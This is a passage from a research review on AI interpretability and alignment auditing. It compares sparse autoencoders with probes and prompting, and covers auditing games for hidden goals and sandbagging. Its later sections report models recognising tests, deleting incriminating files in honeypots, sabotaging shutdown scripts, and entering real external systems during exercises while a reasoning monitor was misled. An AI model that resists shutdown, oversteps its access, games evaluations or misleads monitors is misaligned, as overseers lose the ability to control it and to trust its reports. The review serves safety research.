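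Goodfire had also left alone one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Using a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* suggests that neurons in such models mix fewer concepts than those in dense models, and that the gap widens when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. However, Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model.

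*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, provided independent support by examining what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in two seemingly unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were harder to trace to individual neurons. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to that fact.

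### Labelling a neuron and explaining a computation

The essay's critics mostly accept that many neurons have recognisable functions, but object to what people conclude from this. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford, who has defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far.

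Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. Even 0.01% may be too high by ARC's standard. In a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.01% would be 3.2 million parameters, while the largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

Labelling the parts of the bracket circuit isn't enough to predict how the model behaves. Someone who knew only that one part detects opening brackets and another represents nesting depth would expect the model to close long lists correctly. It fails because it calculates depth as an average, and seeing this requires looking at the connections between the parts. Tigges and colleagues examine connections one neuron at a time, so their work goes beyond labelling. But it doesn't yet explain how thousands of neurons and the attention heads between them produce an answer, and a dangerous plan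 would presumably involve many of them at once.

Another gap is in the texts that researchers use. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody has seen before. They suggest testing Goodfire's descriptions on random words, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. A simple check would be whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

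If neurons pass such tests, they would affect the choice of research direction mainly by speeding up research, since researchers could skip training a second network for each model they study. In the decision model with *p* = 0.5, doubling general work's rate of progress would raise its value from 0.85 to 1.70 per unit of effort, just above the 1.65 for fast work. The doubling is a guess, though, and fast work would benefit too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, already use single neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and find hidden behaviours.

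## Tests of interpretability methods against simpler ones

Good scores on interpretability metrics can mislead. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, with SAEs for trained language models. In many settings, the two kinds of SAE scored similarly on reconstruction and on how easily a language model could explain their features. Researchers therefore also test general tools against simple baselines on tasks with known answers.

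### Detecting a concept

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*. Their main experiment was on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusal training. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to be less prone to this and to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

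They trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak. Other prompts only looked harmful, because the user asked the model to do something innocent with an alarming text, such as count its words. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training data.

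The team measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

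A follow-up experiment suggested one cause was that the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations.

One task is a narrow basis for judging a method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They concentrated on four difficult conditions in which they thought SAEs had the best chance:

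- very few training examples, in some cases only two
- far more examples of one answer than of the other
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
- test data that differs from the training data, for example because it is in another language

Training many SAE probes and reporting only the best test score makes SAEs look better than they are. To avoid this, the team simulated a practitioner who picks whichever of five standard methods does best on a separate validation set, and only then looks at the test score. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test score improved. With plentiful, balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score dropped slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't improve the average score with scarce or unbalanced data either. A validation set would be misleading when labels are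 wrong or test data has been altered, so for those cases the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. Logistic regression did better on average.

In one of the tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all, even though its label was "mentions of living rooms".

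Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Its researchers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to Anthropic's method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probe a better way to combine information across tokens, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent success had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

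Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that SAE-based probes detected personal information better than ordinary probes did. Another group reported an advantage on safety-related datasets, though it compared its SAE probes only with probes that read a single token. Smith and colleagues think that most of the successes in studies with a proper comparison involve simple concepts, which an SAE is likely to capture in one feature. The concept they tested, harmful intent, may be a mixture of many things, and people disagree about what it includes.

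### Steering towards a concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering together. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, so in principle the SAE had a feature for every concept. For each concept, they had a language model write 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. In the steering test, a method had to make Gemma work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the request (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

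score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. If any rating is zero, so is the overall score, so an answer that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge fluently but ignores the user's question scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
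| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

Counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations, was far better at detection than the SAE feature with the matching label. This is partly because a language model wrote the examples and tends to use words that reveal the concept. Choosing the SAE feature by its performance on the training examples, rather than by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Much of the detection problem therefore lay in the labels. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which shows that a direction can predict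 a concept without having much influence on what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a method that uses a model's internals. It was competitive with prompting on the smaller Gemma model but fell well behind on the larger one. Their benchmark therefore helped produce a better white-box method as well as exposing weak ones.

Prompting has an advantage here because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. But it might not have worked in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, where telling the model that it wasn't in a test could have made it more likely to identify the situation as one.

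Wu and colleagues suspected that better labels would help SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this 16 months later in *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For example, a feature that tended to be active in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B scored three to four times as high as it originally had, which was about as well as LoRA had done in *AxBench* but still below prompting.

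The improvement is real, but it applies to selected features. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and label, and also filtered for features likely to steer well. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but a researcher who needs to steer a particular concept may still find that the SAE has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running products.

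### Finding things nobody was looking for

A fair comparison between an SAE and a probe requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. SAEs can be used without either step, and their clearest successes have come where people did not yet know what to look for.

Smith and colleagues had one such success while preparing their experiment. One of the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones detected question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods. The SAE had therefore helped the competing linear probe, whose near-perfect result might have been worse without it.

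Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They also found an SAE feature that seemed to detect bad grammar in a well-known collection of sentences, but it often didn't match the labels people had given them as grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the original label for about 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature was considerably more accurate than a linear probe trained on the original labels.

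But the team could make both discoveries without an SAE. When they ran the linear probe for AI writing over ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, and the grammar probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. An SAE still has some practical advantages. Researchers can look up existing descriptions of its features, and they can see several separate patterns where a probe gives one blended direction. How much these advantages matter depends on how often researchers would have thought to check the probe in the same way. Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand.

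Sam Marks of Anthropic thinks SAEs are also useful for correcting a model when no available data isolates the problem. In the comments under the DeepMind post, Marks gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues removed the SAE features connected with gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is now less confident that the method will work on harder cases, but still thinks few other methods could attempt them. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems and most of the rest to cases like this one. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often, because people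 could put the same effort into collecting better data.

### Auditing games with human teams

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which four teams searched for a model's hidden goal and the researchers knew the answer. The goal was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what people want. The researchers planted the goal by training the model on invented documents, then trained it further to conceal the goal when people tried to get it to confess. Three of the four teams found the goal. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

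White-box methods only partly explain this result. SAEs did help to extract the goal, but the successful teams also had the training data, and some of them won largely by searching it, as Nanda and colleagues noted. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, worked well for finding the goal and requires no access to activations. Marks concludes that simpler methods can reveal more about training data than people had realised, which is unwelcome for interpretability in general.

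Taylor and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a later game, where auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests of ability). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify them. A sandbagging model's wrong answers look much like honest mistakes, so its outputs may contain little evidence of sandbagging.

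### Games with automated auditors

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can start afresh every time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging either of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

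Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They planted each of 14 flaws in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. The flaws included flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and cheating on programming tasks by writing in the answers the tests expect. Two copies learned each flaw from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. For half, they used only examples of evasive answers. For the other half, they also penalised confessions, which made the models' flaws harder to uncover.

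The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box. Each had a second language model write a large variety of prompts for the target:

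- Openings of ordinary documents for the target to continue, outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Prompts that made the target write the user's side of a conversation raised it to 53.2%.
- First words for the target's own answers raised it to 51.6%.

When the agent had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone. The improvement came mostly from trying many different inputs.

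White-box tools helped on some of the easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and had only seen examples of evasive answers, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while document continuation reached 86.6%. On models that had also received penalties for confessing, the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. The worst tool, steering the target towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The target often confessed to flaws it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

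Interpretability tools did help in some cases. One model argued against regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 attempts. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

In other cases the tool supplied the evidence but the agent failed to use it. For the model that cheated on programming tasks, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It is an example of the gap between potential and actual benefit that Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same SAE, so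 the ranking may partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5. The gap affected black-box tools too. In two thirds of the attempts in which the agent could have used document continuation without help from a second model, it never did.

*Pando* (2026) tests when a model's internals reveal something its answers don't. An agent sees a model's answers to ten questions and must predict the model's decisions in new cases. The agent may also receive the output of a white-box tool, which examines the model's internals. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, simple prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. White-box methods helped more when the explanations were missing or false, particularly gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the answer.

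Black-box tools therefore lead in the largest published comparison, but mostly on models whose outputs reveal what they are hiding when prompted in enough different ways. Researchers worry most about a model that would reveal nothing under any number of prompts. The sandbagging game and *Pando* come closer to that case, and black-box methods do worse in both.

### How well a planted flaw stands in for a natural one

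Researchers have to plant the flaw in the model themselves to know the right answer, and doing so leaves detectable traces. Training on a narrow topic changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. In earlier work, Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after such training, and an AI agent could use the difference to identify the topic much more accurately than by prompting. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training would probably be more spread out, and there would be no matching model without the flaw to compare it with.

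Planting flaws in models can also make black-box tools look good. A model that learned its flaw from documents tends to reveal it when continuing a document, because the task resembles its training. On models that learned from demonstrations and were penalized for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Testing only on the easiest models would have made nearly all the tools seem useful.

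In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in a set of clinical models, scored each model on criteria for a well-made model organism, and had an agent look for the bias. The scores related to the agent's success in a similar way whichever tools it used. So two studies may disagree about a tool because their researchers made the models differently.

A test could instead use behaviour that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool that helps to find planted flaws will help with natural ones. It proposes counterfactual experiments on ordinary model behaviour. An agent predicts how the model would respond if some detail of the situation were different, and researchers run the experiment to check the prediction. They then compare how accurately agents predict with and without a white-box tool. But researchers can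 run these experiments only on behaviour they can already produce, while an auditor may have to find behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

For now, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a dangerous future system. A tool that works only on models whose flaws were planted by training on documents has a clear weakness. Success on every kind would be encouraging, but a flaw that arose naturally could still differ from all the planted ones.

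### Two readings of the SAE results

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues blame their slow progress in 2024 on relying on SAE reconstruction scores. They say they learned far more from tests such as the one in which the prediction about robust probes failed. They now recommend that researchers who already know what they want to study build a dataset for it instead of using an SAE.

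Marks thinks the DeepMind team chose the wrong test. Even an SAE that perfectly broke activations into concepts people understand might not produce more robust probes, because a probe that uses few concepts may have no advantage over one that uses many. In that case the experiment refutes the idea that probes using fewer concepts are more robust, but doesn't show how good SAEs are. Marks would accept a test in which people read the features and decide which ones the probe may use, because that would use what makes SAEs different. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar. They had a language model rank features by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This helped on two of three tasks, but far too little to make up for the loss on unfamiliar data.

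Another commenter suspected that the SAE had found the model's own version of harmful intent, which may differ slightly from what people mean by it. A probe trained on people's labels would then score higher, even if the SAE described the model's internal workings more accurately. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a request.

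Nanda replied that the change of direction didn't rest on this one experiment. Attempts at several other tasks had also failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Smith and colleagues concede that, in hindsight, they are less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But safety teams need to detect harmful intent, and if a probe does it almost perfectly and an SAE doesn't, the SAE has a practical problem whatever the reason.

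Whether SAEs were judged too early depends on how fast they were improving. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, which accompanied the study of 113 datasets, points out that many great scientific advances took years to produce results and that some future form of SAE might do better. The study tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. Steering improved far more when Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they labelled and selected an existing SAE's features. The two results suggest that early scores understated what SAEs could do, at least for steering, but that waiting for better designs would have gained little. Smith and colleagues find it extremely hard to tell a fundamental defect from one that somebody will fix, so they want researchers to try to repair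 a known defect instead of making further small improvements in reconstruction.

Marks is closer to the DeepMind team than this argument suggests. Marks believes that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Anyone who accepts this should expect early tools to outperform simpler methods in some fair comparisons, and should be worried when they rarely do. On Gao's view, a method could achieve little until understanding is nearly complete, so losing to a linear probe in 2025 is only weak evidence against such a method. But then its supporters can't use early practical successes as evidence for it either, and have to rely on tests of explanation such as causal scrubbing.

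## What fast work on current models has produced

Researchers who study a flaw in a released model can't check their findings against a known answer, as they could if they had planted the flaw themselves. Their work can still show how much a team learns about a real problem in weeks or months, and how much of that is useful once the model is no longer in use. The published cases are a selected sample, because most come from the companies that built the models, which decide what to publish, and because people seldom write up a short project that found nothing. Companies also investigate only what they notice. In 2026, Anthropic's first search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents the company has since reported.

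### Weakening test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers had two reasons to suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was recognising their tests. As training went on, the model wrote more often that it was being tested. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text also became more active in an SAE trained on its middle layer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, explains that this mattered because researchers could set aside the runs in which Sonnet mentioned a test, but not those in which it noticed and wrote nothing.

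They tried to suppress this awareness with 14 directions, of which ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and took the difference:

v = h(fictional) − h(real)

They then ran the model on test scenarios and, at every token, replaced its activations *h* with

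h′ = h − αv

which pushed the model towards treating the situation as real. They adjusted the strength α by hand, because a small value has no visible effect and a large one makes the model incoherent.

The main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model a chance to do wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, and in more than 80% of cases it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Steering along any of the 14 directions made such remarks rarer. Most directions left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

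The well-known figure of 8% is the highest in a range of results, each based on 100 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample of their kind, eight misaligned actions are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The effect of steering also varied with the type of scenario. It raised the rate from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero on a set about financial crime, where the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time.

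To check whether any strong disturbance would cause misbehaviour, the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features and saw no misaligned actions. But they matched the strength of the random features only to that of the other SAE features, not to the directions from prompt pairs, which had their own strengths. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the most effective direction came from a prompt pair, so the control is a weaker test of the main result than it seems.

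A direction meant to represent "this is a test" might also contain part of what makes the model behave well. The prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one transcript, with its test awareness suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files while doing its routine work and wrote nothing about whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have made it reason worse.

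Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the same honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. So test awareness probably explains some of the improvement between the two models, but not all of it.

The 8% figure is little evidence about any later model, but Anthropic has kept investigating whether its models recognise tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage in which Anthropic declines to publish full results from one group of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* lists evaluation awareness among the subjects it investigated, and the company later used natural language autoencoders to look for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude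 Mythos Preview appeared to recognise tests even more than Opus 4.6 did. In June 2026 Anthropic found that the activations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The later audits thus returned to the same question more than they repeated the exact procedure. Outside Anthropic, Hua describes a similar project in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, using models deliberately trained to act differently when tested.

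### Training on the test and teaching reasons

Test awareness was probably not the only reason for Sonnet 4.5's perfect score, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios that closely resembled the 100 honeypots. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained on such scenarios, and its experiments show why this training was risky.

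Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of honeypots, scenarios that tempted it to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, kept about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and be open with people, which led the model to explain why it declined, and trained on those responses with the instruction removed.

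In another dataset, a user described an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the model itself faced no temptation. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
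| Test-like scenarios in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets differ in size but produced equally good results on the honeypots. The team also ran automated audits covering a much wider range of situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment in those audits, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Sonnet 4.5 fits the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on the honeypots.

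A company that had relied on the honeypot score would have overestimated its progress, because training on cases so similar to the test made the test less reliable. The remedy was a second measure that did not resemble the training data. The fast experiments were still useful. Kutasov and colleagues chose a quick form of training so that they could try many datasets, and they credit much of their success to that.

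It is less certain that teaching reasons caused the improvement. The advice data differed from the honeypot data in setting and quality as well as in how much it explained. When the team skipped the final rewriting step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so advice alone achieved little. Other experiments do support the broader idea. Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks.

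Anthropic has applied these techniques to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so their use has extended beyond the models on which the team developed them. Those were all Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that the details may not suit other companies. They also admit that they don't fully understand why several of the techniques work, which limits how well they can predict the results elsewhere. Gao would see that as a reason to look for a deeper explanation. Problems have continued to appear outside the original tests. In later case studies, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human who was acting on their behalf.

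### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the shutdown instruction

Google DeepMind's investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, was smaller and involved no training. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. Google DeepMind recreated the situation and varied the instructions, running each version 1,000 times.

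| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice arrives partway through the problems | 7% |
| The prompt also warns of the notice and tells Gemini to comply | 84% |
| The prompt states that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| It also states that a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown request arrives only after the problems are finished | 100% |

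The 7% figure makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was. DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. In many of the other runs, Gemini tried to save its results, submit its answers early or read the script, but did not sabotage anything.

The team based its explanation on Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its work. In 89% of these runs, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team predicted that removing the conflict between the task and the shutdown would end the resistance, and tested this by ranking the instructions and by moving the shutdown to the end. The last two rows of the table are harder to explain if the model had a strong wish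 to survive.

However, the clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because the model sometimes stopped using its tools altogether as a way of accepting shutdown. The 1,000 runs without resistance show only that the true rate of resistance in this exact setting is probably below about 0.3%.

The same wording worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs for each version. When Palisade clarified its own instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own version of the experiment, and they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Some Codex models later resisted even with DeepMind's wording, so that prompt does not work on every model. But other researchers can reuse the procedure of reading the model's reasoning, guessing what the conflict is, and changing the instructions to test the guess.

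A commenter objected that the study had not shown the behaviour to be harmless. A model that reasons "I can't finish if I'm switched off" is following the logic that worries safety researchers, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. A clear instruction may outweigh that logic today without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A defender of the study replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment could no longer count as evidence for such a tendency but had not ruled it out. The commenter thought this distinction missed the point. Finding a prompt that overrides the reasoning does not measure how strong it is or whether longer training on tasks strengthens it, and the commenter wanted researchers to measure both.

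### What internal evidence added to Anthropic's incident investigations

Gemini wrote down the confusion that explained its behaviour, but in Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the models' written reasoning at first led investigators to the wrong explanation. Four Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Although the models were told in the exercise prompts that there was no internet access, a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models regularly wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

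In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. The evidence against the earlier explanation came mostly from black-box experiments on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

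The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with changes. At one decision point, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route.

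Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly for a different reason. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. A fix based on one model's mistake might therefore have done little for the other.

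The white-box evidence was much weaker. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found before a particular word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the lens detected words expressing uncertainty at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoders described the surroundings as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called them simulated.

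These results suggest that the model may have had doubts it did not write down. But 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoders produce such descriptions by mistake, and their descriptions are sometimes made up. The autoencoders also described some of the model's answers to later questions as "building a justification for continuing", which might reveal hidden rationalisation or might just summarise an answer that openly argued for continuing. Anthropic calls the internal evidence "weakly suggestive" and trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

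White-box work had produced a related warning before Anthropic released Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless actions for users, and that its activations indicated awareness that these actions broke the rules. But the pre-release audit did not reveal how severe the problem could become, because it never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Better tools for reading activations would not have helped much unless someone had also thought to test such a situation.

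A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it also treated the model's statements about a simulation as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Researchers also examined whether training caused the behaviour. Anthropic suspects flawed training tasks, especially ones that a model can pass only by cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). To test this, it trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In one simulated exercise based on another company's incident, this model carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. So this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused these incidents. Mildly biased reasoning appeared in only a few percent of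 Mythos 5's training attempts and became no more common as training continued.

Anthropic found no single root cause, but it helped to train on more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by admitting that a task is impossible. Researchers trained another version with more of these tasks, starting from the same midpoint in Mythos 5's training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the new version. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made models lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

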